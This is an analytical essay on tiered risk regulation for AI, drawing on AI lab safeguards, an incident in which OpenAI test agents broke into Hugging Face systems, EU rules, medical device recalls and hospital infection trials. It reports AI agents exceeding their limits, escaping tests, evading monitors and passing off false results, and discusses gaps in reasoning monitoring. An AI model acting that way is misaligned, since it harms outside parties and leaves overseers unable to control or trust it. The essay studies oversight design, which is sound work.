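When a system's tier is uncertain, the usual approach is to assume the higher tier until someone shows that the lower one is safe. This is often sensible because missing a dangerous system can do far more harm than a false alarm. Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic later explained that, because of improving test results, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

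Anthropic's policy at the time already treated doubt as a reason for more protection. Anthropic also argued that acting early let it test and refine the safeguards before they were essential, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. The classifiers added only a moderate amount of computation, but they would sometimes block legitimate questions.

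Putting doubtful models in the higher tier makes the tier less informative to outsiders. Suppose that 10 models have clearly crossed a threshold and 9 of them are dangerous, while another 30 are doubtful and 6 of those are dangerous. If only the clear cases are in the higher tier, 90% of the models there are dangerous. Adding the doubtful ones puts strong safeguards on six more dangerous models but lowers the share to 15 out of 40, or 38%. A government that sees a model in the higher tier then has much less reason to act.

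Anthropic's doubts weakened its case to other companies and governments, even though it had put safeguards in place.

Companies can avoid much of this loss by separating safeguards from claims about danger. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security for Astra while saying only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it postponed the formal designation until it had better evidence. Outsiders could therefore tell that the added security was a precaution and did not reflect a finding that Astra had reached that level. Anthropic was equally open that its ASL-3 decision was precautionary, but the ASL-3 label covers both precautions and confirmed findings, so anyone who sees only the label can't tell which applies.

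Precaution also depends on the company being able to meet the next tier's requirements. Opus 4.6 was already under ASL-3 security, so the main extra step was to write a report on the risk of sabotage. At the levels above, the safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide, and assuming the higher tier whenever there was doubt could mean stopping development. A company in that position has a strong motive to conclude that its model clearly belongs in the lower tier.

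Placing a model in the higher tier does not guarantee that its safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapons classifiers did not cover traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms. Anthropic had chosen the higher tier out of caution, but the models ran without one of that tier's main protections for these users.

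### Safety cases instead of fixed tests

If tests cannot show which side of a threshold a model is on, a developer could instead have to argue that releasing it is safe enough. A safety case sets out that argument as a main claim, the smaller claims it depends on, and the evidence for each. Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The quick biology tests supported the first kind, and once models pass them, the developer has to rely on one of the others, which are harder to make.

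According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic now puts less emphasis on whether a model has passed a threshold and more on the overall risk. Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but still judged catastrophic risk to be low. Both judgments can be right because an assessment of overall risk, unlike a capability test, takes safeguards into account.

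A structured argument also exposes its assumptions. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists ways its case on misalignment could be wrong, including that models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. A critic can challenge the assumption behind each one, but would have much less to examine in a test score of 60%.

Small changes in the assumptions can greatly alter the conclusion. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model is seriously misaligned at 5%, and the chance that monitoring would miss sabotage at 10%. If these are independent, the chance of both is 0.5%. But a misaligned model may be unusually good at hiding. If monitoring would miss such a model's sabotage 60% of the time, the chance of both rises sixfold, to 3%. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, which is a reason not to assume independence.

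Safety cases have failed in older industries. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe. AI developers may be just as confident in their own models, and they also have a product to release.

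Developers therefore need an independent reviewer with the power to reject the argument. METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, even though METR agreed with the claim. METR published that review in May 2026, about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

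## Neglect of the lower tiers

Doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 and Astra emerged because their developers were testing both models closely. Systems in a low tier get far less attention, so a mistake about one of them can last for years. Suppose a regulator classifies a product as low-risk and so requires no tests, logs or incident reports from its maker. Some years later the regulator reviews the category, finds hardly any evidence of harm and keeps the product in the low tier. It would have found just as little evidence if the product were hurting people, because nobody had to record the harm.

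### Many small risks

Low-tier systems can also do more harm in total than high-tier ones, simply because people use them so much more. The expected number of harms is

expected harms = number of uses × chance of harm per use

If people use a low-tier system a million times a year, and each use has a 1-in-100,000 chance of harming someone, the system causes ten harms a year on average. A high-tier system used ten times a year, with a 1-in-10 chance of harm each time, causes one on average. The low-tier system is almost certain to harm someone during the year, compared with a 65% chance for the high-tier system.

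The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the same pattern in disease in 1985. A mother under 30 was very unlikely to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but mothers in this age group had so many babies that they had about half of those with the condition. Laboratory infections may be similar, since the less dangerous microbes caused most of the recorded cases.

Every harm has equal weight in these counts. If each harm from the high-tier system is ten times as severe, the two systems do equal damage, and if it is a thousand times as severe, the high-tier system does a hundred times as much damage. A regulator therefore needs to know both how often people use a system and how dangerous each use is.

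Errors are also harder to notice in the low tier. Suppose the 1-in-100,000 figure was a guess and the true chance is 1 in 10,000. The system then harms 100 people a year instead of ten, but they are scattered among a million uses, and each may think they were just unlucky. If the regulator had underestimated the high-tier system's risk by the same factor, all ten uses would end in harm, and somebody would soon notice.

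### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during OpenAI's internal tests of how well its models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which carried out most of the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that about 700 agents took part. Each agent was a separate run of a model, working without human direction.

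OpenAI had rated Sol High in cybersecurity, the lower of its two levels. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card*, Sol could find flaws and pieces of attacks, but in tests it could not carry out a whole attack on a well-protected target by itself. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Sol needed full safeguards only before deployment. During development it needed only security controls, which are mainly meant to prevent theft of the model. OpenAI has not published a rating for the research model, which it never intended to release.

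OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had expanded the system by then, so the July version might have been slower.

OpenAI's leaders explain the gap differently than the company does in its written posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, monitoring was off because the company had underestimated what the research model could do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on his blog that the incident showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber abilities, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman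 says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote instead that it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, namely frontier training runs and internal use of frontier models.

These explanations are compatible, since a company that underestimates a model will probably also underestimate the danger of testing it. METR's investigation doesn't settle the matter, because METR examined the models' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation or remedies, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

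In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) also said it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off because the test was meant to measure cyber ability. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks attacks, but a monitor that only raises an alarm would not have interfered with the measurement.

### The tier rule or plain error

The tier rule is partly to blame. As far as the published ratings show, OpenAI could run these tests without monitoring and still comply with its framework. One possible exception is the clause that requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a High cyber model widely inside the company. METR reports that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, which a strict reader could call wide use.

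A more accurate rating would not have solved the whole problem. OpenAI finds out whether a model is Critical by testing it, so duties that begin at Critical come too late for the first tests. Acting while the rating is still in doubt, as OpenAI did with Astra, is better than waiting for a firm finding, but somebody still has to run the preliminary tests, when the model may be least predictable.

OpenAI also made plain errors. Its technical report on the incident describes several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff linked it to one of the cyber tests but advised that the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take a compromised system offline and fix the flaws it had found. Cyber tests resumed two days later, before the leaders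 handling the response understood how significant the agents' behaviour was.

The underestimate may have been avoidable. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already indicated that frontier models could carry out an attack like this. OpenAI had some evidence for its lower estimate, because Sol had failed to build a complete working attack on two web browsers. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* had warned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

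So the rule mostly explains why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning when the tests began, while error explains why the tests continued after people saw signs of trouble. A stricter rule would have achieved little if staff had treated its alerts as they treated the one on 27 June. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who faults OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. He thinks a model should be reassessed each time it gains a new ability during a long task.

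OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model of Sol's capability or higher uses tools. A High model therefore gets some of the protection during development that the framework had required only at Critical. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, whereas in June the presumption was that work would continue. The monitoring requires roughly 20% extra computing, though the figure varies a good deal between workloads, and an overhead of that size helps explain why OpenAI had been selective. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said its new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach.

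The new rule still depends on someone judging whether a model has reached Sol's capability, and Pachocki blamed the missing monitoring on a misjudgement of this kind. OpenAI's technical report sets a wider goal of monitoring every workload that gives a model tools. It also describes stronger basic protections across all research infrastructure, with extra safeguards for riskier work. Because the basic protections are uniform, a model that OpenAI underestimated would still get them.

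### Companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes

A product can also end up in a low tier because lawmakers were thinking about a different kind of harm. Character.AI lets people hold long conversations with invented characters. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after using it for months, and his mother sued the company that October. Other families brought similar cases. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. In January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle several of the lawsuits, including his mother's, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

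The lawsuits were American, but the EU AI Act shows how a tier's rules can fail to address the danger of such services. The Act doesn't list companionship among its high-risk uses. Its main requirement for providers of companion chatbots, which began to apply only in August 2026, is to make clear that the chatbot is an AI system. Character.AI was already reminding users that its characters were not real people, but a teenager can know this and still become deeply attached to a character.

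Since February 2025, the Act has also prohibited systems that exploit vulnerabilities people have because of their age. This could cover a companion chatbot, but only if the chatbot materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority would need evidence of this, and the Act doesn't oblige providers of companion chatbots to report harm that their users suffer. In the United States, much of what the public knows about Character.AI came from bereaved families and their lawyers.

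Even a small risk matters when a product has so many users. Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of technology, found in 2025 that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, then more than a million people, had conversations in a given week that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, so the estimate doesn't measure harm done by the chatbot. But a regulator would need this kind of figure before placing general chatbots in a low tier, and only the company could produce it.

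A single amendment moved sexual deepfakes from one of the Act's lightest categories to its strictest. Under the original Act, an app that made fake nude pictures of real people was neither prohibited nor high-risk. Its provider had to mark the pictures as artificial, and a business using the app had to disclose that they were deepfakes. A teenager who used it on a photograph of a classmate had no duties under the Act, because it doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for private purposes. Labels also do little for the classmate, because the picture harms her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

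The main problem in this case was how lawmakers categorized deepfakes, rather than missing evidence. In 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were non-consensual pornography. Lawmakers had treated deepfakes mainly as a form of deception, for which a label is a reasonable remedy, but that category did not fit the most common harm.

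The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 contained no ban on such apps. Within weeks, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of women and children. Parliament and the Council then added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Outside estimates put Grok's training compute far above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. A provider can therefore face the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models while a common abuse of its product falls under the lightest rules.

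### Recalls of medical devices

American medical devices have a longer record of harm by tier. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires premarket approval for most of the riskiest devices, and makers usually must supply clinical trial evidence. Most moderate-risk devices go through a quicker process called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Many of the simplest devices need neither approval nor clearance.

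In 2011 Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most serious because the device could cause serious health problems or death. Only 21 of the devices (19%) had gone through premarket approval, the strictest review. Another 80 (71%) had come through the 510(k) route, and eight (7%) had been exempt from review.

Devices cleared through the quicker 510(k) route had about four times as many serious recalls as devices with premarket approval, but there were far more of them. In fiscal years 2003 to 2007, according to the US Government Accountability Office, the FDA cleared about 12,000 devices through 510(k) and gave about 170 original premarket approvals, a ratio of roughly 70 to 1. The recall and approval counts cover periods that overlap only partly, and counting approved changes to existing devices would narrow the gap between the two ratios,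 but a device with premarket approval was clearly more likely to have a serious recall than one with 510(k) clearance.

A later study supports the objection. Dubin and colleagues (2021) followed more than 28,000 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. Companies recalled about 27% of those with premarket approval and about 11% of those with 510(k) clearance, and the risk of the most serious kind of recall was about seven times as high for the approved devices. The FDA's sorting therefore put many of the most dangerous devices in the strict tier. Orthopaedic devices seem to be an exception. Day and colleagues (2016) found that those with 510(k) clearance were 11.5 times as likely to be recalled as those with premarket approval.

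Recall rates are an imperfect measure of danger because they also depend on how closely devices are monitored. The FDA often requires further studies of a device after premarket approval, and those studies can uncover faults that would go unnoticed in a device cleared through 510(k). Some of the difference that Dubin and colleagues found may therefore be due to closer scrutiny.

The base-rate objection also doesn't answer part of Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen's argument. Even if very few 510(k) devices are dangerous, the recalls show that some could kill and that the FDA's review had not identified those in advance. The FDA can also clear a new device because it resembles an older one that has turned out to be faulty, and the new device can have the same problems. In 2023 Kadakia and colleagues found that a 510(k) device was about six times as likely to have a serious recall if the older device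 used for comparison had had one.

### Scarce attention

Defenders of tiers can accept all of this and still argue that inspectors are few and must go where the harm is worst. An inspector who spends a week on film recommendations has a week less for a model that might help to build a weapon. Unlike a pandemic, many low-tier harms can also be reversed, and courts can compensate the victims.

The earlier example strengthens this reply. If an inspector could examine each use of a system beforehand and stop the harmful ones, preventing one harm would take ten inspections on average in the high-tier system and 100,000 in the low-tier system. An hour of inspection would therefore prevent only a ten-thousandth as many harms in the low tier, even though that tier causes ten times as many harms overall.

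But inspecting each use is the wrong way to protect people in the low tier. If one design change, such as a warning or a safer default, prevented half of the low tier's harms, it would prevent five a year, more than a perfect inspection of every high-tier use would. The developer would make the change once, and it would apply to all one million uses. Scarcity is therefore a good argument against extending the high tier's audits and safety cases to lower tiers, but a much weaker one against protections that need little supervision, provided that the regulator knows enough about the low tier to choose sensible ones.

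### Random checks, incident reports and lower thresholds

Random checks are one way to find faults in lower-tier systems, and they work best when the faults are common. Suppose 10% of the companies that used Article 6(3) of the AI Act to declare a system not high-risk were wrong to do so. An authority that checked 29 of these companies at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong declaration. A few hundred checks would give it a decent estimate of how many declarations were wrong. Complaints and tip-offs cannot provide that estimate because they don't come from a representative sample.

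Random checks are nearly useless for rare harms. If one use in 10,000 harms somebody, a regulator would have to examine about 30,000 uses for the same 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Having people report harm when it happens would work better. In the example of the system that was ten times as dangerous as its regulator believed, 100 people a year come to harm. Even if only 5% of cases lead to a report, the regulator receives five reports a year, when it would have expected one every two years.

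Fault reports can lead a regulator to move a product to a stricter tier, as happened with automated external defibrillators in the United States. The FDA had let these machines, which are kept in places like airports and offices to restart hearts, reach the market through the less strict 510(k) route, but its fault-reporting system still covered them. Between 2005 and 2014 it received about 72,000 reports of defibrillators failing, and in 2015 it began to require premarket approval for them. The change took a decade, but a regulator that collected reports only on devices in the strictest tier would have had much less reason to act.

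Reporting rules for AI mostly follow the tiers. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents from providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk, and California's SB 53 requires them only from developers above its compute threshold. Even the top tier may not be fully covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that Europe's reporting rules may not reach the research model that did most of the work, because OpenAI used it only internally.

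The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases of AI agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or passing off false results as real. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A company that recorded every incident, whatever the model's rating, could have connected the sightings in May with the alert in June.

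Incident reports have their own biases. People report dramatic events more readily than slow ones, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model ranked her unfairly. If every developer had to report every odd answer, serious cases would be hard to find among the trivial ones. A short form for events that injured someone, or in which a system bypassed its restrictions, would take little enough effort to require of every tier.

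Companies can also add lower thresholds, as Google did with its Tracked Capability Levels. These give staff an agreed point at which to start examining a model, but they work only if the duties at the lower threshold include the missing protection. OpenAI's High level was a lower threshold, and it didn't help in July because it did not require anyone to monitor a cyber test. Some models will also fall just below any added threshold, and for those the policy still depends on the tests being right. So far Google has not set a lower threshold for cyberattacks, the area of OpenAI's July incident.

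## Evidence for uniform protection from hospitals

A large American hospital trial directly compared sorting patients with protecting them uniformly. Some intensive care units tested patients for a resistant bacterium and treated only the carriers, while others treated everyone without testing. By then, HIV had already led American hospitals to stop using diagnoses to decide which patients' blood required precautions.

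### From diagnosis to standard precautions

In 1970 the CDC published a manual with seven isolation categories for infectious patients, each with a colour-coded card for the door, bed or chart. Staff had to learn only a few routines, but some patients were placed under more precautions than their disease required, as Garner recounts in *Guideline for Isolation Precautions in Hospitals*. By the mid-1970s, 93% of American hospitals used the system, although nobody had tested whether it prevented infections. In 1983 the CDC offered an alternative that listed the precautions for each disease separately. This avoided unnecessary precautions, but staff were more likely to make mistakes, especially when the disease was rare or the diagnosis was late or wrong.

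Under either system, somebody had to suspect an infection before staff took extra care. In the 1980s health workers caught HIV from patients' blood, and many carriers had no diagnosis. From 1985 CDC therefore advised hospitals to take blood precautions with every patient, an approach known as universal precautions. CDC's *Recommendations for Prevention of HIV Transmission in Health-Care Settings* (1987) explains that medical history and examination "cannot reliably identify all patients infected" with HIV or other viruses in the blood. Staff were to wear gloves whenever they touched blood, cover their eyes and mouth when it might splash, and never recap used needles.

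The HIV test already available detected at least 99% of people who had been infected for 12 weeks or more, under the best laboratory conditions. But most people take 6 to 12 weeks to develop the antibodies it detects, so it could miss recent infections, and in an emergency the result might come too late. The test was therefore less useful for sorting patients in practice than the laboratory figure implied. CDC left hospitals to decide whether to test patients as well, and said the benefit of routine testing was unknown.

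Universal precautions still required staff to distinguish between body fluids, though not between patients. The precautions covered blood and certain other fluids, but not urine, sputum or vomit unless blood was visible. Hospitals in Seattle and San Diego developed a rival system that covered all moist body substances. Garner reports that many hospitals claiming to use one system were using the other. Gloves may also have given some staff a false sense of security, leading them to wash their hands less.

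The 1996 guideline merged the two systems into standard precautions, which apply to every patient and cover all body fluids except sweat. It added a second tier for infections that spread through the air, in droplets or by contact. A patient with tuberculosis, for instance, also needs a private room with special ventilation. If a patient's symptoms strongly suggest such an infection, staff apply the second tier until they have a diagnosis. Hospitals therefore ended up with a common minimum and stricter tiers above it, as laboratories did under the WHO's 2020 manual. CDC's 2007 revision kept the second tier's three categories, according to CDC's *Executive Summary*.

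Universal precautions reduced contact with blood. In *Are Universal Precautions Effective in Reducing the Number of Occupational Exposures*, Wong, Stotka and colleagues (1991) had 277 doctors fill in a daily questionnaire before and after two hospital services introduced the precautions. The doctors had about 8.5 incidents per month of patient care in both periods, but the number in which blood or another fluid touched them fell from 5.07 to 2.66 because they wore gloves or other barriers more often. A second study, *Frequency of nonparenteral occupational exposures to blood and body fluids* (1991), found that yearly skin contacts with blood fell from 35.8 to 18.1 per worker after training.

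Both studies relied on workers' own reports and had no comparison group, so news about AIDS might have made staff more careful anyway. Neither study showed a fall in infections. The second tested its participants for HIV, but nobody who reported skin contact had caught it, so there were no infections to compare. Compliance remained incomplete long afterwards, which limits how much a uniform rule can protect people. *Medical Education* (2009) reports that between 25% and 75% of medical trainees had at least one work-related exposure to blood or body fluids a year.

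### Treating every patient for MRSA

The REDUCE MRSA trial provides much stronger evidence because it assigned hospitals at random. MRSA is a strain of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists common antibiotics. Many people carry it harmlessly in the nose or on the skin, but it can cause serious infections in very ill patients. Huang, Septimus and colleagues (2013), in *Targeted versus Universal Decolonization to Prevent ICU Infection*, compared three policies in 43 hospitals with 74 intensive care units:

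- Staff tested patients on admission, and wore gloves and gowns with carriers.
- Staff did the same, but also treated carriers to remove the bacteria.
- Staff treated every patient and did not test on admission. They still took extra precautions with patients already known to carry MRSA.

The treatment was an antibiotic ointment, mupirocin, applied in the nose twice a day for five days, and daily washing with cloths soaked in the antiseptic chlorhexidine. Patients in the universal group were washed for their whole stay in intensive care, while carriers in the targeted group were washed for five days. Huang and colleagues compared 18 months under each policy with the previous year in the same hospitals. A hazard ratio of 0.63 in the table means the rate fell by 37%.

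| | Testing and isolation | Treatment of carriers | Treatment of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Patients during the 18 months | 23,480 | 24,752 | 26,024 |
| Hazard ratio, MRSA in samples taken for medical reasons | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Hazard ratio, MRSA in the blood | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.72 |
| Hazard ratio, bloodstream infection with any microbe | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

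Treating everyone reduced bloodstream infections significantly more than either other policy. Hospitals had to treat 99 patients to prevent one bloodstream infection, and 181 to prevent one positive MRSA sample. Only seven patients in the trial had side effects, all mild itching or rashes.

The advantage over treating carriers is less certain for MRSA itself. The difference between 0.63 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance, and the differences for MRSA in the blood were not significant either. The clearest advantage was against all microbes together, and chlorhexidine acts on many that an MRSA test would never find. The trial is therefore better evidence of the drawback of sorting patients by one danger when they face several than of how often MRSA tests put them in the wrong group.

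The benefit may also be smaller than it appears, because the universal group started with a higher rate of bloodstream infections than the targeted group (6.1 versus 4.8 per 1,000 patient-days) and the two ended at nearly the same rate (3.6 and 3.7). An unusually high starting rate tends to fall by itself. By chance, the universal group included three of the four hospitals that did transplants, whose patients are especially vulnerable. Huang and colleagues reply that they compared each hospital with its own past and that adjusting for patients' other illnesses hardly changed the results. They also point out that the universal group did not start with a high rate of MRSA samples, yet that rate fell too. These are good answers, but they don't fully rule out that the high starting rate explains some of the fall in bloodstream infections. More than half of that fall was in infections caused by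 bacteria that normally live on the skin, as one would expect if the washing worked.

Speed probably helped as well. Test results arrived the day after admission, while universal treatment began on the first day. Half of the patients stayed in intensive care for three days or less, so waiting a day for results used up much of their stay. Treating everyone also saves the cost of testing, which *Patient Isolation Precautions* puts at about $50 per patient. At that price, testing 99 patients would cost nearly $5,000. This corresponds to the testing cost in the earlier cost model, which a regulator avoids by protecting everything.

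Tests can detect only dangers that someone has already identified. In an editorial on the trial, quoted in CIDRAP's *Large study finds no need for ICU MRSA screening*, Edmond and Wenzel hoped the results would encourage hospitals to use measures that work against both "the pathogens of today" and those of tomorrow.

### Gloves and gowns for every patient

A second trial that year shows that making a precaution universal doesn't necessarily make it effective. Harris, Pineles and colleagues (2013), in *Universal glove and gown use and acquisition of antibiotic-resistant bacteria*, studied 26,180 patients in 20 intensive care units. In half of the units, staff wore gloves and gowns for all contact with patients and whenever they entered a room. In the other units, staff continued their usual practice of wearing them only for patients known to carry resistant bacteria.

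The main outcome was how many patients picked up either MRSA or VRE, another resistant bacterium, during their stay. The rate fell from 21.35 to 16.91 per 1,000 patient-days with universal gloves and gowns, and from 19.02 to 16.29 with usual care. The difference between these declines was not statistically significant. Plausible effects ranged from about 6 fewer cases per 1,000 patient-days to nearly 3 more, so a useful benefit remains possible.

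The universal rule did seem to reduce new cases of MRSA, but not of VRE. *Contact precautions for the control of endemic pathogens*, a later review, reports that new MRSA cases fell by 40% in units with the universal rule and by 15% in the others. The MRSA result was barely statistically significant and was one of several secondary findings, and Harris and colleagues say it needs confirmation.

The universal rule had mixed side effects. Staff entered rooms 4.28 times an hour, compared with 5.24 under usual care. That could mean less attention for patients, but adverse events did not increase significantly, and the recorded rate was lower. Staff also cleaned their hands on leaving a room 78% of the time, compared with 63% under usual care.

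One trial tested washing patients with chlorhexidine, which removes bacteria from the patient, while the other tested gloves and gowns, which block one route by which bacteria spread between patients and have to work at every visit. The usual-care units already used gloves and gowns for known carriers, so extending them to everyone else added only part of their benefit. This comparison is a reason to test each uniform protection separately, though it doesn't prove why one measure did better.

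*Extended Barrier Precautions vs Hand Hygiene Alone and Neonatal Sepsis* (Faust, Strecker and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite change, removing a stricter tier, in a trial of 9,731 newborns in 12 German intensive care units. Each unit spent one year using only hand disinfection for babies who carried certain resistant bacteria and another year adding gloves and gowns, in random order. Serious blood infections with the relevant family of bacteria affected 0.5% of babies under both policies.

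Before the trial, Faust and colleagues decided to count hand disinfection as no worse if it raised the infection rate by less than 5 percentage points. That limit was very generous, since it would have allowed a tenfold increase from 0.5%. The results make an increase of more than about 0.4 points unlikely, but even that would mean three-quarters more infections. The extra tier may therefore have added little to good basic hygiene, although the trial can't rule out a benefit that would matter to parents.

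### Resistance and later trials

Treating everyone exposes many more bacteria to the treatment, which may help resistant ones spread. In the targeted group of REDUCE MRSA, about 11% of patients had a known history of MRSA, so a universal policy treats roughly nine times as many people. An 18-month trial may be too short to detect an increase in resistance.

The worry about resistance is well founded for mupirocin. *The impact of hospital wide measures to reduce mupirocin resistance* (Oh and Chen, 2025) reports that a Singapore hospital that used the ointment heavily found 31.6% resistance in 2013. The hospital later restricted it to use in the nose. In *Chlorhexidine and mupirocin susceptibility of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus isolates*, however, Hayden, Lolans and colleagues (2016) tested bacteria from REDUCE MRSA and found no clear difference in resistance between the three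 policies, though they had too few resistant samples for a precise answer.

Evidence is mixed on whether exposure to the antiseptic chlorhexidine makes bacteria less sensitive to it. A British study, *Increased Usage of Antiseptics Is Associated with Reduced Susceptibility in Clinical Isolates*, found that bacteria became less sensitive as hospitals used more chlorhexidine, but that the trend later levelled off. *Sustained chlorhexidine susceptibility in clinical MRSA isolates despite recent exposure* reports a laboratory experiment in Zurich in which ten of the less sensitive MRSA samples did not become harder to kill after repeated exposure.

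The hospital company that hosted REDUCE MRSA adopted universal treatment in all its intensive care units in 2013, and its hospitals provide the best evidence on long-term use. In *Nasal Iodophor Antiseptic vs Nasal Mupirocin Antibiotic*, Huang, Septimus and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 137 of them to keep using the antibiotic mupirocin or switch to iodophor, an antiseptic to which they expected little resistance. Mupirocin still worked better, as samples with *Staphylococcus aureus* were about 18% more frequent with iodophor, relative to each group's earlier rate, though rates of bloodstream infection did not differ.

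The researchers also compared the mupirocin hospitals with untreated patients from 2009. Universal treatment reduced samples with *Staphylococcus aureus* by about 48%, compared with 59% in the original trial, and bloodstream infections by 70%, compared with 60%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and a comparison with patients from a decade earlier is weak evidence, but resistance had clearly not made the treatment useless. Concern about resistance has still slowed adoption. In a 2021 survey, 63% of American hospitals washed all intensive care patients with chlorhexidine, but only 37% also treated every patient's nose.

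Uniform treatment was less successful outside intensive care. *Universal vs Targeted Chlorhexidine Bathing and Nasal Decolonization in Hospitalized Patients* describes the ABATE Infection trial, which covered more than 500,000 patients on ordinary wards in 53 hospitals. Treating everyone had no significant overall effect on bloodstream infections, although a later analysis suggested a benefit for one subgroup. In intensive care, a cost analysis found that universal treatment saved hospitals money. But REDUCE MRSA treated everyone within intensive care, which is itself a high-risk tier because it is reserved for the sickest patients. Together, the two trials support protecting everyone within a high-risk group more than they support protecting everyone in the hospital.

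### Which conditions hold for AI

Uniform protection worked well in hospitals when the measure was cheap and mild, when sorting patients by risk was slow or unreliable, and when one missed carrier could infect other people. AI safeguards vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

A short incident report is cheap for a developer to write and doesn't make a model less useful, so it resembles a daily wash. An audit or a full safety case is much more expensive. Strict biology filters are harder to compare, because they may mainly burden users with harmless questions. Whether a safeguard is cheap also depends on the developer's size, since a large company can spread the cost of a monitoring system over far more users.

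The condition about sorting holds for many AI systems, and in biology it holds more strongly than it did for MRSA. Hospitals got test results the next day, whereas the laboratory trial of AI help for beginners took over a year and ended without a clear answer. Unlike bacteria, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because testers needed only 25 days to establish that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level. But even a fast test's result comes too late to guide precautions during the test, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

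Whether harm spreads from missed cases depends on the system. If a misclassified model ranks job applicants unfairly, it harms those applicants but doesn't make the next company's model unfair. But an agent that escapes its test environment can damage other companies, and anyone can copy a dangerous model once its weights are public. Criminals can also switch models, so one developer's mistake may undo part of another's work. Nobody has measured how much of the total risk from AI comes from this kind of spread.

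Chlorhexidine had the advantage of working against many kinds of microbe, and some AI safeguards are similarly broad. Monitoring everything an agent does may catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for, while a filter for questions about weapons catches only those questions. This is a reason to use general measures for the common baseline and narrow ones for the higher tiers.

Little is known about the AI counterpart of antibiotic resistance. Bacteria adapt by chance mutation and by exchanging genes, but people adapt deliberately and can share a new jailbreak within hours. If every developer used the same filter, a method that defeated it once might work everywhere. But wide use would also expose weaknesses sooner, and developers can update a filter much faster than drug companies can produce a new antibiotic. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

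AI companies could test some of this, for example by randomly assigning internal projects either to monitoring only where staff expect danger or to monitoring throughout, and comparing how often agents break their restrictions. An independent team would have to check both groups' records in the same way, because otherwise the fully monitored projects would look worse just because more of their incidents were noticed. Serious events would probably be too rare to compare. REDUCE MRSA recorded more than 1,000 bloodstream infections during its 18 months, while METR's collection of AI agents misbehaving contains 44 cases from many sources. A trial would therefore have to count smaller, more frequent events, such as attempts to reach a blocked website, and assume that reducing them also makes serious ones less likely.

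## Uniform duties in AI policy and what they cost

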